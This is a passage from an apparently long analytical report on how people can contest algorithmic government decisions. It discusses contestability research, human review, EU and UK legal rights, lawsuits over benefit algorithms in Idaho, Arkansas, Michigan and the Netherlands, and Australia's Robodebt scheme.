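Some researchers have started designing tools for the people who help claimants. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, developed an interface to help social counsellors understand and challenge a welfare fraud detection system. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) more ambitiously suggests that the AI interface that explains a decision could also tell claimants about deadlines, procedure and the evidence that would strengthen their case. The article accepts that an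 agency might slant the explanations to discourage appeals, but replies that reasons written by officials have the same weakness. Such an interface could be a cheap way to raise the appeal rate, which in the arithmetic above matters more than anything reviewers do. It would help least where fear keeps people from appealing, since someone who is afraid of the housing authority may not confide in its chatbot.

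### What people say about losing control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how the British public feels about handing government work to AI. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed answers from 1,198 members of an online panel that resembled the UK population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read three short descriptions, on tax, welfare and bail, each in one of five randomly assigned versions. One version described officials doing the work, and another described AI doing it with clear benefits. The other three also described AI's benefits, but each added one warning, either that government would become dependent on AI, that its decisions would be hard to contest, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

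Participants then rated statements on a seven-point scale, including "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". The benefits version raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the feeling of lost control by 0.36 points from a starting level of 4.14. That feeling reached 5.36 with the warning about contesting decisions and 5.43 with either of the other warnings. All three warnings lowered trust below its starting level.

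In a pre-test with 301 people, those who read the warning about contesting decisions also agreed less, by 0.90 points, that they could effectively challenge unfair treatment by the state. The researchers included this question to check that people had understood the warning, so the result shows that they believed what they had just read.

Most of the 1.22-point rise in felt loss of control came with the added warning paragraph (about 0.86 points), and the rest came with the account of AI's benefits (about 0.36). No version described human officials whose decisions were hard to contest, which many people would also find alarming, so the experiment can't show how much of the reaction is specific to AI.

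The study also measured attitudes towards government in general. Nobody in it lost any money or had the chance to appeal, and feeling a loss of control could make people more or less likely to appeal. Anger might push them to complain, but someone who blames "anonymous forces" has found nobody to blame, in the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, and so may not complain. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues came closer to an actual dispute in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, where they interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes about a system that detects illegal holiday lets. But people who describe what they would need to contest a decision may still not contest one when they receive it. An agency could test directly what leads people to appeal by sending randomly chosen claimants different versions of a refusal letter and counting who appeals.

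### What an explanation can prove

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, asked 14 European experts in AI regulation and design how explaining a decision relates to contesting it. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions, then discussed the fraud detection algorithm of the CAF, France's family benefits agency, from the standpoint of an imaginary claimant it had flagged. They distinguished individual challenges from collective ones, and courts from other channels, and stressed that neither explanation nor contestation is effective if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values of trustworthy AI. These are the opinions of specialists, several of whom the researchers already knew, and no claimant took part.

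*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two aims that people often confuse. Someone who accepts a refusal may want to know what to change so that the next application succeeds, while someone who contests it thinks the decision was wrong and wants it reversed. The usual technical explanations suit the first aim better.

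Suppose a model flags a woman for a benefit fraud investigation. A common type of explanation, called a counterfactual, gives a small change that would have produced a different result. In her case, the model would not have flagged her if she had moved house once last year instead of twice. She finds this absurd because two people so alike should be treated the same. Even if she is right, this shows only that the model is wrong about at least one of them, and its mistake may be that it would not flag the person who moved once. Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of this result for three popular explanation methods. In each case, a clash between the explanation and a sound intuition shows that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case, which isn't enough to overturn the decision about that person.

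They propose three kinds of evidence that would be enough. The simplest shows that the data was wrong and that correct data would have changed the result. Another shows a relevant fact missing from the model's inputs, such as a letter confirming that the woman moved the second time to escape a violent partner.

The third is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make some choices arbitrarily when they train a model, so the same data can produce many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose 30 out of 100 such models would have cleared her and 70 would have flagged her. Either 30 or 70 of them are wrong, depending on whether her data justify a flag, so a model picked at random had at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. That seems far too high for an accusation of fraud, although it might be tolerable for deciding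 whom to send a reminder.

This evidence applies better to predictive models than to the formula that cut Mrs Doyle's care, which follows a policy and has no rival models that could give a different result. In both cases the agency holds most of what the person would need. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data used about them and try other inputs on the model. Stewart makes a similar proposal and suggests that a licensed representative could run the tests in high-risk areas. This might answer the likely objection that open access to a fraud model would teach people how to evade it.

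Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025, many of them against private companies. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers won 101 of the 109 in which they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and 1 of the 11 in which they obtained none. This doesn't show that access to evidence wins cases, because lawyers choose strong cases, and Stewart acknowledges large selection effects. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with good cases are more likely to be able to do anyway. The win rates also leave out 17 of the 28 disputes without access, which were still going on.

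### Whether human reviewers correct the software

Many governments respond to concerns about automation by promising that a person will check the result. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies, including laws, draft laws, official guidance and documents about American risk-scoring tools. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised the official's discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely.

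Green then compared the policies with research on how people work with algorithms. Automation bias, the deference to computers that worried Citron, persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

American judges, by contrast, often overrule risk scores. They tend to do this to detain people the tool recommended for release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In experiments, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight than other considerations.

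Explanations did not help the reviewers in these studies, and sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations. An agency that improves its explanations for claimants may therefore make its own reviewers less critical. Having people record a preliminary decision before they saw the algorithm's suggestion did help. Green notes an exception in Allegheny County, where one evaluation found that child-welfare staff overrode many of the screening tool's errors.

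Most of this evidence concerns officials who check a result as the software produces it. Appeals differ because the person has objected and may have brought new evidence. Green is pessimistic about these later reviews too, but the British benefit figures are somewhat more encouraging. DWP changed 16 per cent of the initial decisions it reconsidered, while the tribunal overturned 65 per cent of the decisions it heard, most of which DWP had already reviewed and upheld. The comparison is rough, because people who persist probably have stronger cases and no algorithm was involved. Still, it suggests that a reviewer's independence matters a lot, and laws that require only "a human" don't guarantee that independence.

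Review also needs staff. On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was talking about AI tools on the department's networks and wanted strict limits on what they could do. His remark is not evidence about benefit appeals, but the arithmetic there is similar. An agency that makes 100,000 decisions a month needs about 110 full-time reviewers to spend ten minutes checking each one, and with 11 reviewers it can spend only one minute on each.

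Green concludes that an agency should have to show that its human oversight works before adopting an algorithm. This is practical because the agency could slip cases with known errors into a trial and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Rights that depend on who decided

European and British law give individuals some of what they need, but only for certain decisions.

| Provision | Decisions covered | What the person can demand | Applies from |
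|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and to contest the decision | 25 May 2018 |
| Article 22C of the UK GDPR | Significant, solely automated and using personal data | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and to contest it | 5 February 2026 |
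| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | Significant decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III to the Act | A clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 (see below) |

Article 22 of the GDPR is weaker against governments than it looks. It allows solely automated decisions when national or EU law authorises them, and a benefits agency would normally rely on this exception. The authorising law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but the safeguards in the table are mandatory only for decisions based on a contract or consent. It is also disputed whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes the argument that it must give this right, because nobody can contest a decision without an explanation.

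It is uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply because the EU amended the AI Act in 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems in fields such as education, migration and access to essential services. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's guide, *Digital Omnibus AI*, the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 has not changed, and the amendment postpones only particular obligations and types of system. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the main duties for high-risk systems, so it appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and an agency that receives a request for an explanation before December 2027 could argue that no such systems legally exist until the postponed rules take effect.

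The largest gap is in cases where an official formally makes the decision. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that Article 22C doesn't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. The person affected has to rely on general public law, including officials' duty to make reasonable inquiries. Article 22 of the GDPR has a similar limit. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that limit in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

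Regulators in both places have said that a rubber stamp doesn't count as human involvement. But to prove that an official only rubber-stamped the result, a claimant needs to know how long the official spent on the case and how often the agency's officials disagree with the software. The agency holds those records, and she can use the right to information that might help her get them only after she has shown that the decision was automated.

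Article 86 avoids this problem because it applies to decisions based on an AI system's output whether or not an official signed them. However, it gives people a right only to an explanation, not to a human review or a new decision. It also doesn't cover simple formulas, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

If Mrs Doyle lived in Britain, her care cut would arguably be a solely automated decision, because her nurse can't change the result. Article 22C would then entitle her to have a person review it. If the agency let the nurse override the formula, the decision would probably no longer be solely automated. The nurse could then help her, but she would have no statutory right to a second opinion if the nurse accepted the computer's result. She could still use the ordinary appeal. Legislators could avoid this trade-off by attaching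 these rights to any decision that software materially shapes.

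## Court cases: what it took to challenge a system in use

People who fall outside these statutory rights can still sue, and lawsuits are the main reason outsiders know how several government algorithms worked. In all four cases in the table, a court ruled against the government. The Dutch case took almost two years from filing to judgment. Idaho had still not replaced its formula 14 years after the first cuts.

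| | Idaho | Arkansas | Michigan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software produced | A yearly care budget | Weekly hours of home care | Findings of unemployment fraud | A list of people to investigate for fraud |
| First harm | July 2011 | 2016 | Late 2013 | No identified victim; law passed in 2014 |
| Main lawsuit | 2012 | 2017 | 2015 | 2018 |
| Decisive ruling | March 2016 | May 2018 | July 2022 | February 2020 |
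| Legal ground | Unfair procedure and an arbitrary formula | No proper public notice of a new rule | Unfair procedure | Right to private life |
| What became of the system | Still in use in 2025, with safeguards | Replaced after 2018 | Automated fraud findings ended in 2015 | Ended in 2020 |
| Who received money | Participants got earlier budgets back | No general payout | A class of claimants shared $20 million | Nobody |

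### Idaho: proving that a formula is wrong

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home instead of in an institution. An assessor interviews the person and usually a relative or guardian, then fills in a form of about six pages. Software starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts money for each answer. For one claimant in 2011, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for age, added $8,881.87 for living situation, and then adjusted the total for the other answers. Federal judge B. Lynn Winmill described these steps in his 2016 ruling in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*.

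The claimants learned of the formula from letters dated July 2011, which cut their budgets without explanation. Courthouse News reported that some lost more than half. The state health department said the reasons were "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, represented the claimants.

They sued in 2012 under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which forbids a state from taking someone's property, including benefits they already receive, without a fair procedure. Winmill blocked the cuts, restoring about $30 million a year in assistance, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2015. Winmill had meanwhile let 16 people represent everyone in the programme, about 3,600 at the time, so that a win would cover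 them all.

The lawyers could then use the court's powers to find out how the department had built the formula. It had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and thrown out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest had ID numbers that matched nobody in the department's systems, or had missing or absurd payments, including a budget of $24 million for one person. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733. Winmill put the loss at 66 per cent, which leaves out the first 1,300 records. Counting those, 79 per cent of the original records were not used in the formula.

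The department answered that 733 records were enough for statistical significance. Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested there were also unknown ones and that quality control was poor. One region had far too few records for its size.

The best evidence about the results also came from the department's own staff. The department had never counted how many people received too little, but a manager estimated that about 15 per cent of the programme's 3,600 participants, or 540 people, might need more than the tool gave them. An analyst put the figure at up to 10 per cent, or 360 people. The department had also once run a stage in which a person reconsidered the computer's figure. After this review, 62 per cent of budgets went up, but the department later abolished the stage.

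Claimants could not have established any of this from their own files. With access to everyone's files, they could have done it with fairly little work. If nurses reassessed 200 randomly chosen cases and found 20 budgets too low, the share of all budgets that were too low would probably be between 6 and 15 per cent. But those files contain other people's medical records, and without a court order the agency decides who sees them.

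The lawsuit also delayed fixes to the tool. The manager testified that the department had always meant to test it regularly, but had received legal advice to stop testing and improving it during the case.

In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily. He found the appeals process inadequate too. Hearing officers had no power to change a budget, and managers judged requests by an undefined "health and safety" standard without explaining their refusals. The department relied on volunteers to help people with severe disabilities through this process, and 859 participants had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them. Winmill ordered the department to define the standard and to secure a competent helper for each person before confirming a cut. Because each side's expert had a different view of the correct formula,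 he did not specify one and told the parties to agree on a plan for improving and testing it.

They settled instead, and Winmill approved the terms in January 2017. The department agreed to introduce a new tool, aiming to do so within two years. Until then, people could keep their older budgets if those were higher. The department missed that goal and then a court deadline of June 2022. Winmill held it in contempt for failing to take every reasonable step to comply, although he thought it a close call, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025). He ordered it to pay the claimants' lawyers for one year of monitoring. After 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements". The state was still choosing a tool that September, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds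 online update on assessment tool* (2025).

### Arkansas: a rule without proper notice

Nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a person needed until 2016, when the state switched to an algorithm called RUGs. It sorted people into groups by their assessment answers and gave each group a set number of hours. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by lawyers who fought the change, describes the results as devastating for people with conditions such as cerebral palsy and quadriplegia. The people affected learned of the algorithm when their hours were cut. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) recounts that one of them asked the state to turn it off and return to human assessment, and that nobody there could explain why that person's hours had fallen.

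Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and had Alzheimer's disease, won the first victory in October 2016, a federal order that barred the state from reducing her care until it sent her an adequate explanation. She died 11 days later, Davis reports in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. The order applied only to her, and the state could have complied by sending her a letter that explained the reduction better.

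In 2017, Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and several other recipients argued instead in state court that the department had changed a rule for the whole programme without properly notifying the public. Its published notice had not made clear that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the department in November 2017, and the trial judge struck down the rule in May 2018. Citron had argued ten years earlier that agencies were making rules through software without public comment, and a court had now treated the adoption of an algorithm as that kind of rulemaking.

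Claimants who rely on this ground don't have to prove the algorithm wrong, but the agency can adopt the same algorithm again if it gives proper notice. The department tried to bring it back by emergency rule within days, and the judge blocked that too.

The lawsuit exposed errors that nobody had noticed in more than a year of use. Lawyers and experts examined the code and its documentation and found that the system did not properly account for cerebral palsy or diabetes, according to the AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018). Some errors were in the assessment model and others were in the programming. Someone checking only whether the code followed the model would have missed the errors in the model itself.

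Arkansas replaced RUGs with a simpler system, which found 30 per cent of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. *Medicaid Home-Based Care* reports that many people's care was cut before they could appeal, although their lawyers had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. The dispute reportedly ended in a settlement of $460,000 for three people, which would mean that others who had lost care in the same way got nothing from it.

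### Michigan: seven years to win damages

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared benefit claimants' statements with their employers' reports and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. It then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could find fraud by default. Many people never saw the questions because they had found work months earlier and no longer logged in. The penalty could reach four times the disputed amount, plus interest. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone, it concluded that 93 per cent were wrong.

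The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in 2015, according to *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), but this did not compensate the people it had already accused. Some had learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds. Grant Bauserman, whose refunds the agency seized in June 2015, sued for damages that September with two other claimants. The agency cancelled its findings against him soon afterwards, but the case went on for seven more years.

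The first obstacle was a state law that gave people six months to notify the court of a claim against the state. In 2017 an appeals court counted the six months from the date of the fraud notices and dismissed the case. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court decided that the six months began when the state took someone's property. By that count, Bauserman and one other claimant had acted in time, but the third was still too late.

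The agency then argued that nobody could claim damages from the state for breaching its own constitution. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in July 2022 by four votes to three, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million. It had separately refunded about $21 million it had wrongly collected.

Most American claimants can't expect compensation. The main federal civil rights statute doesn't allow damages against a state, and the Michigan claimants depended on a one-vote majority in a state court. Orders about future payments are much easier to obtain, as in Idaho, but they don't compensate someone who has already spent a year without enough care or lost a home while paying a false debt.

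### The Netherlands: suing without a known victim

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let the Dutch social affairs ministry combine 17 categories of government data about people in selected districts, including their taxes, debts, housing and benefits. A secret risk model then flagged people for investigation. (SyRI was separate from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, though some papers merge them.) The authorities had no duty to tell people they had been flagged, and investigators still had to decide whether anyone had committed fraud. A resident would therefore have found it very hard to show that SyRI itself had harmed them.

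Whoever sues must have standing, which means having enough at stake in the result. American federal courts are strict about this. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court turned away lawyers and journalists who feared secret surveillance, because they could not show that the government was about to intercept their own messages. A case like the one against SyRI would probably have failed in an American federal court before any judge looked at the system.

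Dutch law lets organisations sue to protect a general interest, so a group of civil rights organisations brought the case in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They knew of SyRI because parliament had passed a law for it. They might not have known about a system that an agency had bought and started using without such a law.

On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a good reason to use new technology. But they objected that the state had refused to reveal the risk model, fearing this would help people evade detection, so neither the court nor the people whose data it used could check whether it worked properly. The law had too few safeguards to make up for this secrecy. The court did not find that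 SyRI had discriminated against anyone, although it saw a risk of this in a system used on poorer districts.

The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. Nobody received compensation, because the case had no identified victims. In 2024 parliament passed another law on sharing data between agencies. Critics nicknamed it "Super SyRI". The ruling therefore did not settle whether the state may run a similar system with better safeguards.

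### When the formula is secret

How a court treats the state's secrecy often decides who wins. A court in The Hague counted it against the state, while other courts have let it count against the individual.

Before sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison, a Wisconsin judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The company treated the weights behind the score as a trade secret. Loomis challenged the sentence, but in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court found no breach of due process, partly because the score had not been the deciding factor and partly because Loomis could check the answers that went into it. Checking the answers would not, however, reveal a bad weight. The court required future reports to carry warnings about the tool's limits.

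Teachers in Houston did better in challenging their school district, which rated them with a vendor's algorithm based on pupils' test results and used low scores as a reason to dismiss them. According to the AI Now Institute, the vendor let the union's expert see the system only under extreme constraints, and the expert could not interpret it. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled that the teachers could go to trial because they had no way to verify scores that could end their careers. He let the vendor keep its code secret but found that the district might have to give up the policy. The district settled, agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000 in legal fees.

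I find it hard to reconcile the two results except by the weight that each tool carried.

 

Houston could dismiss teachers mainly because of their scores, while the Wisconsin judge had other reasons for the sentence. The official's account of how much a score mattered is therefore very important, but a defendant can rarely test it.

In Idaho, the assessor used a scoring booklet of about 20 pages and copied the points by hand onto worksheets. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at the booklet but not copy it, and hearing officers would not order the department to produce it. The publisher said that copying would cost it sales and teach people which answers to give. Applying the *Mathews* test, Judge Winmill weighed these objections against the risk of error and decided that people must be able to submit the relevant pages to a hearing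 officer. A protective order could stop the pages from spreading further.

The replacement then failed because of the same problem. The department chose an assessment called SIS-A, whose publisher barred people on Medicaid from reading the manual. The claimants' lawyers asked only for access on request, with an acknowledgement of the copyright, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023). Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that a complete ban "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", as quoted by the ACLU of Idaho (2023). After that, the publisher would no longer work with Idaho and the department had to start again, which set the claimants back several more years.

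European courts moved towards disclosure in 2025. In February, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about a private credit score that a company can't defeat a request for an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the person asking. In September, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a transparency foundation, the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio had first asked for the code in 2018, and it used freedom of information law, so it did not need to find someone BOSCO had wrongly refused.

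### What a case costs

Commonly reported figures for the Idaho case are 2,000 hours of lawyers' time and more than $40,000 for experts. Winmill's 2016 ruling awarded $400,234.26 in fees for four years of work. That would be about $200 an hour for 2,000 hours, which roughly supports the reported hours, though the ruling gives no total. The ruling doesn't confirm the spending on experts, because its $481.46 award for costs can't have covered them. Governments that lose American civil rights suits usually have to pay the winners' lawyers, but often not their experts.

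The department tried to keep $173,547.50 out of the award, including fees for time the lawyers spent investigating the budget tool. Winmill refused, because understanding the tool had been crucial to everything they won. A later dispute over the deadline for the new tool added $115,380.

These sums are small beside the benefits at stake. The 2016 award was about $111 for each of the 3,600 participants, and little more than 1 per cent of the assistance the injunction restored in one year. Ethel Jacobs's case cost far more per person. The court awarded her lawyers $83,787, about half of what they had asked for, according to Davis. Citron had warned of this imbalance in cases with a single claimant.

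Even when a class action is worth the money, someone has to fund years of work without knowing whether it will win. Non-profit organisations did this in Idaho and Arkansas. The AI Now Institute, which brought together lawyers from both cases, says such challenges are extremely resource-intensive and that experts able to interpret a system can be hard to find. A state with a small legal aid office could use an equally bad formula and never have to defend it in court.

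### Deference, and the checks an agency skipped

Judges are reluctant to decide whether a formula is a good one. The Houston teachers also argued that their scores were too inaccurate for any government to use. They lost on that point because the constitutional test requires only that a policy have some rational connection to a legitimate aim, and a crude tool can meet that standard. Claimants therefore do better when they can point to something the agency failed to do.

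In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges challenged the police's use of live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a watchlist, on crowds in Cardiff. He complained that the police had scanned him while he was shopping in December 2017 and at a protest in March 2018. The system deleted the data of people it did not match, so he had no record to prove he had been scanned, but the police did not dispute that he could sue.

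Bridges lost in 2019 but won on three grounds in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. The rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The police had completed a data protection impact assessment before using the system, but wrongly assumed in it that the scanning did not infringe privacy rights. Britain's public sector equality duty also required them to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, and they had not done so. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, citing commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the police from checking.

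Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was. This spares a claimant the hardest part of the Idaho case, because it is much easier to show that an authority never tested a system than to test it from outside. The remedy was correspondingly modest. The court declared the past use unlawful, and the force later resumed facial recognition under revised policies.

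The equality duty covers only discrimination. Under a broader British rule, a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The rule comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he had not found out whether it could manage a reasonable selection without them, and the House of Lords ruled against him.

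Huq explains that this duty to inquire is weaker than it sounds. The authority itself initially decides what to ask and how far to go. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that a court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough to decide, even if further inquiries would have been sensible or desirable. The missing information has to be so central that deciding without it was irrational.

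Huq argued in December 2026 that the duty should nevertheless cover AI tools, so that an official who relies heavily on a recommendation would have to look into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. The amount of inquiry required would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the tool. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the ordinary rationality test is demanding enough for this, and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an official relies on a system, the less rational it is to know nothing about it.

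Huq's argument requires no new legislation, and it would cover the cases that Article 22C leaves out, in which an official signs the decision. A challenge based on it would probably succeed against an agency that had made no inquiries. It would be much weaker against an agency with a favourable report from the vendor, because a court could find it rational to rely on that report even if an independent test would have been better. If Mrs Doyle lived in Britain, she could ask whether anyone had checked the formula on people with dementia, but the agency might be able to answer her with a single weak study.

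### What courts achieve, and which harms they miss

Courts have powers that Mrs Doyle's other routes lack. In Idaho they made officials answer questions under oath, and the answers supplied most of the evidence against the tool. Unlike an ombudsman, courts can bind an agency that disagrees with them. They ended SyRI and Arkansas's algorithm. Redden and colleagues identified 61 paused or cancelled systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and found that legal action was a factor in 19 of them, though there were usually several causes.

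Lawsuits reach only some harms. The claimants in Idaho, Arkansas and Michigan could each point to a letter, a seizure or a cut, and had lost money or care that the law already treated as theirs. No letter goes out when a program sends more police patrols to a street or puts a family lower on a list. The early American victories also relied heavily on agencies' failure to give notice and explanations, according to the AI Now Institute. An agency can correct that failure without improving its formula. The institute adds that such claims may get harder to bring as automated systems become more widely accepted.

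Nobody can work out from court cases how common harmful systems are. Even among people who complain, many settle or give up before a court publishes a ruling. The systems that courts do rule on may be unusually bad, or may simply have affected people who lived near a determined lawyer.

The cases provide more evidence of what an early review could have found. Idaho's unusable records were in the department's files before it sent out the first budget. In Arkansas, a tester who entered data for a few people with cerebral palsy and showed the results to experienced nurses might well have noticed the problem. South Wales Police could have asked for an independent accuracy test, or bought from a company that allowed one. These things are easier to see in hindsight, and careful people miss things too. When Idaho chose SIS-A, the working group that compared the options included the claimants' lawyers,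 and apparently nobody thought to ask whether the people being assessed could read the manual.

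## Public inquiries: how Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal lasted for years

Public inquiries can establish who inside a government knew a system was harmful, and when. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which examined Australia's automated recovery of welfare debts, obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses before it reported in July 2023. In the Netherlands, a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials about the wrongful recovery of childcare benefits and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020. A broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law") in February 2024.

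### Income averaging

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services began in 2015. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each fortnight's payment on that fortnight's earnings. The department compared these reports with the yearly earnings employers had given the tax office. If the figures didn't match, it told the person to go online and explain. If the person didn't reply, or the department rejected their explanation, software spread the employer's figure evenly across the period the employer had named, often the whole financial year. The department then demanded repayment of any benefits it appeared to have overpaid based on these averages.

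Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage but the wrong one for a person who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the remaining 13 on benefit with no earnings. The table uses a simplified benefit of A$550 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
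|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$100 |
| False overpayment | None | A$450 |

This person owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850. The department's 10 per cent penalty brings it to A$6,435.

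The mistake was hard to spot because the yearly total, A$26,000, was correct. Some people logged on, recognised their employer and their annual pay, and confirmed both. The department did not warn them that it would use their answer to calculate a debt.

According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials had previously used mismatches to pick about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and checked each one, often with the employer. The new scheme was meant to review 866,857 mismatches from three financial years with as little staff time as possible. Its designers left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The department asked about earnings up to five years old, although it had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months.

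By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those subject to the online system. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off another A$1.751 billion in debts. Some of these people had been overpaid, but averaging could not show which ones or by how much.

### Warnings before the launch

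The department had evidence against averaging before it affected anyone under the scheme. In 2014 its analysts compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had worked out by hand. Just over 95 per cent differed, according to a government summary of the inquiry's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The figure counts an error of one dollar the same as an error of thousands, so it doesn't show how large the differences were, but the department had a strong reason to find out.

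Human Services made the payments, while a separate department, Social Services, was responsible for the law behind them. In late 2014 a Social Services lawyer advised that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015 a Social Services official strongly advised a deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, against the proposal. The paper that went to ministers in February still mentioned that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, approved further work on the proposal, including work on any change to the law.

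The law was not changed. By March 2015, officials at Human Services had removed averaging from the description of the scheme and written that the way income was assessed would not change. Cabinet's budget committee approved the measure on 25 March. The package it belonged to was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, which gave the government a financial reason to keep the measure going.

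Cabinet approval is a kind of pre-deployment review. The ministers who approved Robodebt missed an unlawful calculation that two departments already knew about, because they had to rely on a description written by people who wanted the scheme approved. A reviewer who ran one seasonal worker's pay records through the calculation would have found the problem in minutes.

Human Services also released the system in stages, but its managers didn't wait for results before expanding it. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people who were sent a letter made contact, so most recipients were likely to have their income averaged. Nobody properly evaluated the pilots. In September 2016 the department went from a final trial of around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week.

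### Tribunal decisions that changed one debt at a time

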